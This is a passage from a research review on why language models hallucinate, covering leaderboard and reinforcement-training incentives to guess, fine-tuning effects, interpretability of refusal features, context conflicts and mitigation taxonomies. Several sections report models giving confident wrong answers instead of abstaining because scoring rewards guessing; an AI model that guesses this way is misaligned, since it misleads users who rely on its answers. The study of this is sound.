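Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The extra guesses raise GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so only about one in ten of them is right. GPT-5-mini was therefore mostly right to abstain before, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would have penalized it for abstaining.

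The main experiment used four leading models of the time, and the table shows their results without any help. The net score is right answers minus wrong answers, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The "wrong" column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, question only | Wrong, question only | Net score, question only | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
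| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 7 | 14 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and it helped Grok 4 a great deal. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below the zero they would have got by refusing every question.

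Kalai and colleagues then added a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". On the bare questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to about 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it improves the net score.

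When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the results at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at zero, so the researchers replaced the agreement check there with a step that picks the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points in that case doesn't measure the effect of abstaining.

So scoring models by accuracy can discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard that works. But the experiment changed the prompts and the marking, not the training, so it can't show whether accuracy-based tests made these models guess in the first place.

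### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Hallucinations may also survive because of the examples developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. An example answer written by a person may contain a fact the model never learned in pretraining. Training on that answer might teach the model to state things it hasn't learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the data used to fine-tune PaLM 2-M, a Google model. The model learned these facts slowly. As it learned them, its wrong answers about facts it had learned before fine-tuning increased roughly linearly. Stopping fine-tuning early avoided most of the harm.

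Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models and looked for its cause. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered the question about it correctly under varied prompts, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. They use "hallucination" narrowly to mean a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning.

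In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on those other facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data contained only known facts, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations:

- Behaviour cloning: the model learns to answer whether or not it knows.
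- Capacity: new facts push out old ones because the model has limited room.
- Interference: new facts disturb old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate these explanations, they trained the model on invented facts and varied both the number of facts and the kind of name. When the model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the name was a code such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. Forgetting caused by limited capacity should depend on the number of facts, and forgetting caused by behaviour cloning shouldn't depend on what the names look like, so the result favours interference.

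This is good evidence about forgetting, but weaker evidence against the behaviour-cloning account, which is mainly about questions the model never knew the answer to. Testing that account would require comparing how often the model abstains on such questions before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on facts the model did know, so a model could have passed their test and still have become more likely to make up an answer, such as a birthday, when it didn't know one.

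The effect also looks smaller with realistic data. The team fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts fell about 2.5 points from where the model started, though it ended 7.4 points below the best level any training method reached. This kind of forgetting probably accounts for only a modest share of an assistant's false statements.

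### Training that rewards only correct answers

Developers widely use reinforcement fine-tuning to improve reasoning. A model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. If a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer, the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in leaderboards is also present during training, where it directly affects the model's weights.

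*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all with answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other response earned a reward of 0, even though each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. The researchers then asked the models questions that have no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number.

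All four models refused less often after reinforcement fine-tuning. On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Refusals also fell on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, even though the training consisted only of maths. This supports the assumption that a habit of answering can spread from one kind of task to another. But the Qwen model already attempted 70% of the unanswerable problems before this training, so the training worsened an existing habit rather than creating it.

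The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward.

| Model | Refused unanswerable maths, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
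| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the four models changed dramatically, while the smallest needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable maths usually fell by 0 to 5 points, but by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. Accuracy fell further when half the problems were unanswerable, with Llama's average dropping from 36% to 25%.

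Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. A model can learn to spot the fault in an unanswerable question, but a question about Kalai's birthday has no such fault; the model just doesn't know the answer. For solvable problems, the new training still scored a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing remained the better policy whenever the model didn't know the answer. And none of the eight test sets contained ordinary factual questions with answers, so a model that refused 99% of the unanswerable questions might also have refused many that it could have answered.

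### Do reasoning models guess more?

Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's own 2025 evaluation of o3 and o4-mini found higher hallucination rates in these reasoning models than in models without reasoning training. Their experiment suggests one reason for the difference. But the SimpleQA results show that reasoning models don't necessarily have this tendency. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, left 63% of the questions unanswered, while o4-mini left 3%.

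The record since then is mixed. The 2026 *Nature* paper cites the system cards (the reports that developers publish with a new model) for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. According to the paper, the Claude card also includes a net score, so at least one developer now reports a measure that penalises guessing. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the commentary site Live in the Future reported that the model had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. When the model didn't answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, even though the test penalises guessing.

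### Raters who prefer confident answers

Much post-training relies on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who can't check a date may well prefer a definite one to an admission of ignorance. If so, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and the assistant learns to sound confident. Mohsin and colleagues argue in their survey that reward models favour confident, fluent and long answers, and that this makes assistants overconfident.

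This argument is reasonable, but it comes from a survey, not from an experiment that isolates the effect of raters' preferences. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits the argument, though that training could have changed several things. Other evidence points the other way, as Kalai and colleagues list preference training among the methods that have made models repeat fewer popular myths. One guess is that raters catch the falsehoods they recognise and reward the ones they don't, which would explain why popular myths have become rarer while obscure dates and citations remain a problem.

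### What would separate these accounts?

Forgetting is the easiest to tell apart from the others. If fine-tuning has damaged the model's knowledge of a fact, the model will give a wrong answer where it used to give a right one. Stating a penalty for wrong answers might lead it to abstain, but probably wouldn't restore the fact.

The incentive and preference accounts are much harder to separate, because both predict a model that could abstain but doesn't. Grok 4's net score rose by 20 points when the prompt stated the penalty. Either account could explain this, since an explicit instruction could override a habit of guessing learned from tests or a habit of sounding sure learned from raters.

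A better experiment would be to train several copies of one model on the same questions, varying only the penalty for a wrong answer, and then count each copy's guesses on ordinary questions whose answers it doesn't know. Shi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they varied the mix of questions and kept the penalty fixed. To test the role of preferences, one could train two reward models, one on ratings from people who had to check each answer and one on ratings from people who couldn't, and compare the resulting assistants.

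Even those experiments would not settle whether leaderboards are why hallucinations persist, because that claim is about decisions inside companies. The best evidence would be a developer's own records of which candidate models it rejected and why. If developers regularly reject more cautious models solely because they score lower on accuracy, changing the grading could help a good deal. If developers already weigh errors heavily when they choose a model, new leaderboard rules would change little, and it would be better to work on the rewards and examples used in training.

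## What happens inside a model when it hallucinates?

Training can leave a model inclined to guess, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to use it. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second had happened when they tested models on who wrote obscure papers. The statistical theory of pretraining doesn't cover such failures of recall, so to explain them we have to look at the model's processing.

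### Telling ignorance from error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated the two cases by asking each question six times. They classed a fact as missing if the model never gave the right answer and as known if it was right all six times, and they set aside everything in between. Then they asked the known questions again with different lead-ins. One told the model to be entirely factual and precise, and another showed it three other questions with wrong answers. The table gives the share of known questions that each model then got wrong, on two common sets of factual questions.

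| Model | TriviaQA, told to be factual | TriviaQA, after three wrong examples | Natural Questions, told to be factual | Natural Questions, after three wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 18.3% | 9.7% | 21.8% |

For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when the lead-in asked for factual answers. That prompt also had one worked example instead of three, so the request for factual answers may not have caused the error. Still, a harmless change to the prompt was enough for the model to miss a fact it had produced six times out of six.

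The team then added one more instruction, to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and lead-in, but at most 3.2% of the errors on missing facts. Their choice of questions favours this result, since they counted a fact as missing only if the model had already failed six times. Still, the result suggests that rewording a prompt can recover a fact the model holds, but rarely one it lacks.

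The experiment leaves out cases the model gets right only some of the time, so it can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary hallucinations belongs to each group. The errors on known facts resemble what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, which also disappear when the prompt changes.

When a model knows a fact but fails to use it, it is often still certain of its wrong answer, as Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In 10% to 40% of the errors on known facts, the model's certainty was above the cut-off.

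No cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, so some errors would be misclassified anyway. But noise does not easily explain why the same questions tended to produce confident errors under two quite different lead-ins. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one lead-in did so under both, compared with about 4% for randomly drawn errors.

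Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A system that abstains only when the model's confidence is low would let such errors through. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that puts the same question to the model twice and abstains if the answers disagree, but it would usually miss these errors too.

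### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers have found part of the processing that determines whether a model answers at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that people can link to a concept such as Texas or basketball. They then traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

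Haiku evidently didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. Asked which sport he plays, it wrote "Pickleball" when it was simply continuing text without the chat format. As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Tracing the model's internal activity suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model says "Basketball".

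This circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and so did not detect that it lacked the answer. If a different prompt had led Haiku to name a real Karpathy paper, though, the error would be a case of the model failing to use a fact it had.

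Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For instance, one feature fired on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

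Both teams then changed the features to see how the answers changed.

| Model | Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Does not refuse |
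| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" features | Eventually refuses |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 unknown names of each kind | Strengthen the "unknown" feature | Refuses almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 unknown names of each kind | Strengthen the "known" feature | Refuses slightly less often |

In one case, Gemma declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but answered 1 August 1994 when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "known" feature. The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall itself. When they strengthened it, the attention heads that normally extract facts about a name attended less to that name.

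These features were found in the base model, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a representation of familiarity that the model had already learned in pretraining. This fits the behaviour of base models, since pretraining does little to encourage "I don't know" as an answer, even when a model's activations distinguish an unfamiliar name from a familiar one.

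There is good evidence that these features affect refusals, but they only partly explain them. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get a clear effect, and strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes. In the work on open models, the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

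A similar circuit in DeepSeek-V3 might explain the three wrong birthdays, though nobody has tested this. Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers, so it could be familiar enough to switch off a refusal even though the model never learned his birthday.

The circuit is also relevant to the argument that language models are indifferent to truth. It distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and this affects the model's output. That is more than indifference, but a model can still give a false answer about a familiar name.

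### Memory against the passage

A model can also fail to use a fact that is in its context. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calls an error a procedural hallucination if the prompt determines the answer but the model outputs something else. If a user asks whom the old report names as director and the model answers "Ms B", the name stored in the model has outweighed the one in the report.

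*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed a simple mechanism for conflicts between a model's stored answer and the answer in a passage it is given. In this account, some attention heads (memory heads) promote the stored answer, others (context heads) promote the answer in the passage, and no head does both.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, also examined the feedforward components, which store much of a model's knowledge. They compared truthful and hallucinated responses from Llama 2 7B on tasks where the supplied text was accurate and relevant. For each attention head, they measured how closely the response matched the parts of the text the head attended to. The match was closer in truthful responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Feedforward components in the later layers changed the predicted words more in hallucinated responses.

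Sun and colleagues conclude that the late feedforward components add too much from memory, while information that the copying heads take from the passage gets lost before it reaches the output. To test this, they added noise to the copying heads and amplified the late feedforward components. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. So these components matter for getting an answer right, though the test doesn't quite show that they cause the hallucinations the model produces on its own. *INTRYGUE* (2026) found that heads which repeat patterns from earlier text were less active when a model hallucinated despite having retrieved documents, which supports the conclusion about copying.

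Later experiments suggest that this division of labour is not fixed, and that whether a head favours memory or context depends on its input. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B, first with a single false sentence as context and then with a coherent false paragraph. Of the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence test, two had the opposite effect with the paragraph.

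The role of feedforward components is also in dispute. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined two Llama models at the moment they cite a source by number in a long report. Feedforward activity was stronger for correct citations than for wrong ones, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues. In the 3-billion-parameter model, attention and feedforward components also pushed in similar directions when a citation was correct, while the 8-billion-parameter model relied more on separate contributions from each.

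The two results may be compatible. Sun and colleagues measured how much a component changed the predicted words, while Dassen and colleagues measured the size of its update, regardless of its effect on those words. Choosing a source number is also a different task from stating a fact. The later study had only about 100 wrong citations per model, which another language model had labelled. Even so, its result makes it hard to argue that drawing on memory is harmful in general.

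Timing also matters. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that accept images a false sentence about a person, building or artwork, and identified the subject by either name or picture. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave its stored answer 2% of the time when given the building's name and 83% when given a picture.

Normally, feedforward components in the early and middle layers add stored facts to the tokens of a name, and later attention heads extract the fact needed to answer the question. The experiments suggest that when a passage contradicts memory, attention from the name to the passage suppresses this recall. Blocking that attention moved the models strongly towards their stored answers, but most of the shift disappeared when the feedforward outputs were also held at their original values. The models need more layers to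 recognise a building from a picture than from its name, so with pictures the suppression apparently comes too late. The gap between names and pictures varied a lot between models and questions, however, and Gemma 3 27B hardly showed it.

A passage is less likely to override a fact that the model has stored strongly. The 2026 paper *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes setups that bring up the model's own answer alongside the passage. In that paper, Llama followed the passage 85% of the time when it stored the fact weakly and 54% when it stored the fact strongly.

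But small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models by giving them a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for Poland's capital. Larger models generally relied more on memory, but rephrasing the question alone changed the share of answers drawn from memory by up to 95 percentage points in the full results (the abstract gives 80). Post-training reduced reliance on memory by about 13 points on average in the Qwen3 models and increased it by about 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models.

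Researchers therefore seem unlikely to find a single component that makes models ignore their documents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with agents that try to use elements missing from a web page. The list of possible actions in the prompt contributed to the errors, but the researchers could not identify which positions or properties were responsible.

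### How early errors grow

A wrong name early in an answer becomes part of the input for every later prediction, and the attention heads that copy from a user's report can presumably copy from the model's own words too. When errors build on each other this way, later claims in a long answer are less reliable than earlier ones.

The three wrong examples in the first table show part of this effect. With these examples, Gemma's error rate on known TriviaQA facts was 15.9%, compared with 4.0% when it was asked for factual answers. The examples concerned other questions, so the model had no earlier claim to stay consistent with. It may have continued a text in which answers tend to be wrong. In other work that Simhi and colleagues cite, a model that had stated a wrong fact was more likely to then give a false explanation of it, an effect known as snowballing.

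*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found that models answering three-step questions can also invent the remaining steps more confidently when given only a correct first step. Supplying nearly everything removed the effect, which suggests that the models lacked the connecting facts but could have reasoned with them.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Shadows in the Attention*) tried to follow the build-up over 15 rounds, adding more flawed or distracting text to the prompt each time. The measured hallucination rate rose in six small models, but when the added text was mostly accurate, it rose only from about 78% to 90% in Llama 3.2 1B and from about 90% to 94% in Llama 3 8B. The detector flagged any answer that mentioned a name or number missing from the reference answers, so it probably counted many harmless additions as hallucinations from the start. The researchers also supplied the added text,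 and a model's own errors might have a different effect.

The problem is more serious for agents that search and reason in several rounds. *SoK* (2026), a review of such systems, points out that a hallucinated claim from one round can become the basis for the next search. The HalluHard benchmark measures a related effect, in which errors recur across turns of a conversation.

A model can change course partway through a response, though. Lindsey and colleagues traced one response in which Haiku started to comply with a harmful request, then reversed itself at the start of a new sentence. The end of the previous sentence seems to have given it a chance to do so. A short factual answer, such as a birthday, may be over before the model gets that chance.

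### What can probes read about truth?

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If activations carry information about whether an answer is true, a probe might detect an error before a user relies on it. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on true and false statements and tested it on topics that were not in its training data. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

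The following year, Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strongest at the answer tokens, but probes trained on one dataset often failed on others. They also found cases where the activations favoured the right answer while the model consistently wrote a wrong one.

In their work on ignorance and error, Simhi and colleagues gave probes the harder task of distinguishing correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on missing facts. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The probes reached 60% to 70% accuracy when the prompt contained wrong examples and about 50% with the milder lead-ins. Both results are clearly above chance, but they would be a poor basis for choosing a remedy.

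The probes transferred fairly well from one lead-in to another. When they only had to separate correct answers from errors on known facts, they lost about five percentage points on average at one middle layer. But both lead-ins used the same kind of trivia question, so this is a much easier test than a new subject or task. Probes trained on each model's own errors worked better than probes trained on a generic list of true and false answers, perhaps partly because the models rarely made the same mistakes.

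Different kinds of hallucination also produce different signals inside the model. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared factual errors with news summaries that were unfaithful to the article. When models hallucinated in summaries, they paid less attention to earlier text. For factual errors, attention to earlier text showed no clear difference, and the spread of attention over many tokens was more informative. A probe that relies on one of these signals could fail on the other kind of error.

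An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. If the true statements in a training set mention famous people more often than the false ones do, a probe could score well by detecting fame. Even if the activations do carry a signal about truth, later layers may not use it to compute the next token. Huang therefore treats a readable feature as a candidate for intervention and recommends controls such as matched statements with the labels reversed.

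To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe a corresponding change in the output. They have done this for the familiar-name features, which affect whether the model refuses to answer. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. That makes it a moderately useful warning sign, but prediction alone doesn't establish that the feature affects what the model writes.

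Tests that change features also need controls. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the model's usual activations at that layer, and a change that large could disrupt a model whatever its direction. To check for this, they also added random features at the same strength. Without such a check, an intervention that reduced errors would still be weak evidence about the model's ordinary processing.

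### Missing facts and unused facts

What each remedy can do depends on whether the model lacks the answer or knows it but gets it wrong. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question five times and matched remedies to how often it was right. If it was never right, they argue, it needs outside knowledge or more training. If it was right one to three times, the correct answer is only one of several candidates, and the model might do better to abstain. They expect a change to its activations to bring out the answer only if it was right at least four times.

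Changing a model's activations cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned. At best, it could restore the refusal that a familiar name had suppressed. A document could supply the date, but the model would still have to use it, and the experiments on conflicts between context and stored knowledge show that a model can easily favor the stored fact. If the model already holds the correct fact, a better prompt or an internal change might be enough to produce it.

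In practice, it is hard to tell which remedy a question needs. Simhi and colleagues could sort their questions because they had the correct answers and could count how often the model gave them. A user who asks for a birthday usually doesn't have the correct answer to compare against. Consistent replies don't show which remedy is needed either, since a model can confidently repeat a wrong answer even when it holds the right one.

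## How do researchers divide the methods into external and internal?

Many researchers divide the remedies roughly by whether they supply a missing fact or help a model use what it already has. External augmentation gives a model information from outside its weights, for instance by adding relevant documents to the prompt. Internal intervention changes the model's computation, for instance by adjusting its activations or token scores, without adding information.

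Two methods fit these definitions well. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents related to the question and puts them in the context before the model answers. In activation steering, researchers edit the activations while the model is generating text, for instance by pushing them towards a pattern associated with true statements. Fine-tuning, self-checking and knowledge editing (altering selected weights to replace a stored fact) fit badly, and researchers disagree about where to put them.

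### From two lines of research to two labels

Huang traces external and internal methods to separate lines of early work. Researchers developed the external methods by giving models access to a collection of documents, and the internal ones by showing that they could change what a model wrote next without changing its weights. By 2023 or 2024, a developer could use either approach for the same task, or combine them.

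In *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew an early version of the division, between standalone models, such as the ChatGPT of the time, and retrieval-augmented ones, such as Bing Chat. Their broad standalone group included cleaner pretraining data, fine-tuning, knowledge editing, steering, new prompts, debates between models and new ways of choosing tokens. It even included training a model on facts from an outside database, apparently because the model receives no retrieved text when it answers.

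Later papers use "external" and "internal" for different things. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang and colleagues, February 2025) uses both terms and adds a third group for changes to the weights. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the knowledge that agents use. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to models that accept images.

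| Scheme | External side | Internal side | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Retrieval, including training a model to use retrieved text | "Standalone": pretraining, fine-tuning, editing, steering, prompts, debate, decoding | Methods for special domains |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Retrieval, knowledge graphs, self-debugging, splitting a task into steps, debate | Changes to activations, attention or token scores, with the weights fixed | "Model": fine-tuning and editing |
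| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Knowledge bases, rules, specially built training data, models of the environment | Step-by-step and constrained prompts, editing, removal of false knowledge | Decoding and most training methods in one branch, verification in another |
| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Retrieval and added training data | Changed training procedures, attention and decoding | Nothing |

Retrieval is external in every row, and decoding, the choice of each next token, is internal in three. The classification of nearly every other method varies from row to row.

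### The methods that change sides

Fine-tuning is the method whose classification varies most. The 2023 survey classes it as standalone, while the February 2025 study puts it in a third group. Tan and colleagues split it, treating added training data as external and changes to the training procedure as internal. Cossio uses different labels, "architectural" and "systemic", and lists fine-tuning on synthetic or filtered data as architectural.

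The February 2025 study groups knowledge editing with fine-tuning, but Lin and colleagues count it as internal. The two also disagree about prompting a model to reason step by step. The February 2025 study classifies this as external because it works on the model from outside, while Lin and colleagues classify it as internal because it draws on what the model already knows.

Researchers disagree just as much about how to classify self-checking. In Chain-of-Verification, a well-known version, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them and revises the draft. The 2023 survey treats this as a standalone method. The February 2025 study counts a model's debugging of its own response as external, even though the model may use no outside source. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) puts such revision in its own group, separate from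 methods that add knowledge and methods that change decoding.

The February 2025 study even lists one method, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* by Tian and colleagues, among both the external methods and the changes to the model. The 2023 survey's description of the method suggests why. The researchers scored a model's answers for accuracy, either by checking them against an outside knowledge source or by using a language model's confidence in them. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. Training changes the model's weights either way, but only the first kind of scoring brings in outside facts.

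### Where the information comes from, and where the change is made

The classification schemes differ because they mix two criteria. The first is whether the information comes from outside the model or is already in it. The second is whether the method changes the model's input or output text, or its weights and computation.

Tan and colleagues classify methods by the source of their information. External methods improve the model with outside information and internal methods do without it, so new training data is external and a new training procedure is internal. The February 2025 study mostly classifies methods by where they act, so self-debugging is external and a change to the weights is neither external nor internal. Lin and colleagues use both criteria. They count step-by-step prompting as internal because it adds no facts. They also count editing as internal because of where it acts,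 although the corrected fact usually comes from outside the model.

The next table, which is original to this report, classifies the methods by both criteria. "New information" means information relevant to the answer that is in neither the model's weights nor the prompt.

| | Adds new information | Adds no new information |
|---|---|---|
| **Change made outside the model** | Retrieval | Self-checking |
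| **Change made inside the model** | Knowledge editing | Steering |

Suppose a user attaches the old report that names Ms A and asks who runs the institute today. Ms B took over after the model's training data ended, so her name is in neither the report nor the weights. Retrieval can put the current staff list in the context. Knowledge editing can write her name into the weights, where it would be available in every later conversation, but somebody has to know her name first. Neither steering nor self-checking could reliably produce her name. Steering might make the model rely less on the report, which would leave it with an outdated memory or a guess, and self-checking might lead it to hedge because the report is old.

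If the training data did cover her appointment, the methods in the right-hand column become much more useful. A self-check or a change to the activations might then recover a name that was missing from the report.

Researchers usually define external augmentation and internal intervention by both where a method's information comes from and where the method acts. Only retrieval is external in both respects, and only steering is internal in both. Knowledge editing and self-checking each meet half of each definition, so they are sometimes classed as external and sometimes as internal. Fine-tuning belongs with knowledge editing when it teaches new facts, and with steering when it only rewards answers in which a model is already confident.

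### Cases that blur the table

The line between methods that add new information and methods that add none is less sharp than the table suggests. In 2024 Simhi and colleagues wrote that intervening in a model's inner layers "potentially" needs no external resources. The qualifier is sensible, because researchers often need examples that people have labelled true or false to find a direction for steering. Inference-Time Intervention, an early steering method, used the TruthfulQA questions for this. Such labels come from outside the model, but they can only help locate a general pattern for truthfulness, not supply a missing fact such as the name of the institute's director.

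Tan and colleagues' own method is harder to classify as external or internal. Models that describe images sometimes mention objects because of the words they have just written. After writing "knife", for example, a model may add a fork that isn't in the picture. To prevent this, the researchers run a separate program that detects objects in the image. They fine-tune a copy of the model to take the list of detected objects as extra input, then combine the copy's predictions with the original model's.

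They class the method as internal research because it doesn't rely directly on an external knowledge base. But the list comes from another system and enters through the input, which sounds more like external augmentation. One could argue that the detector only interprets the same image a second time, so the method adds no new information as the table defines it. That seems defensible, though the detector may well recognise an object that the model could not.

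Methods in different columns can also depend on each other. Context-aware decoding computes the next token's probabilities with and without the supplied document, and favours tokens that the document makes more likely. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens by comparing two predictions. It changes token scores without adding facts, so it belongs in the same cell as steering. But it needs a supplied document, which in many systems comes from a retriever. The labels therefore suit the individual parts of a system better than the whole system.

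### Dividing by stage

Huang and colleagues instead sorted remedies by the stage at which they thought the error arose: data, training or inference (when a model answers). They treated both retrieval and knowledge editing as remedies for problems with data, because both can fill gaps or correct errors in what a model learned. This groups two methods that use the same source of information but make their changes in different places.

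Steering appears twice in their scheme. Under training, it is a remedy for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which they attribute to human raters' preferences. Under inference, it is a way to make answers more factual. The technique is much the same in both cases, and only the suspected cause differs. Dividing methods by cause helps someone who has already diagnosed the problem, but diagnosis is difficult because the cause is seldom clear from a wrong answer.

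Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, classify methods by the same three stages and by whether they mitigate or prevent hallucination. They define mitigation as improving an output after the model has generated it, and prevention as changing the data or the training beforehand. The distinction could help a developer decide how early to intervene, because correcting outputs adds work for every answer, while improving the training data takes a lot of work once.

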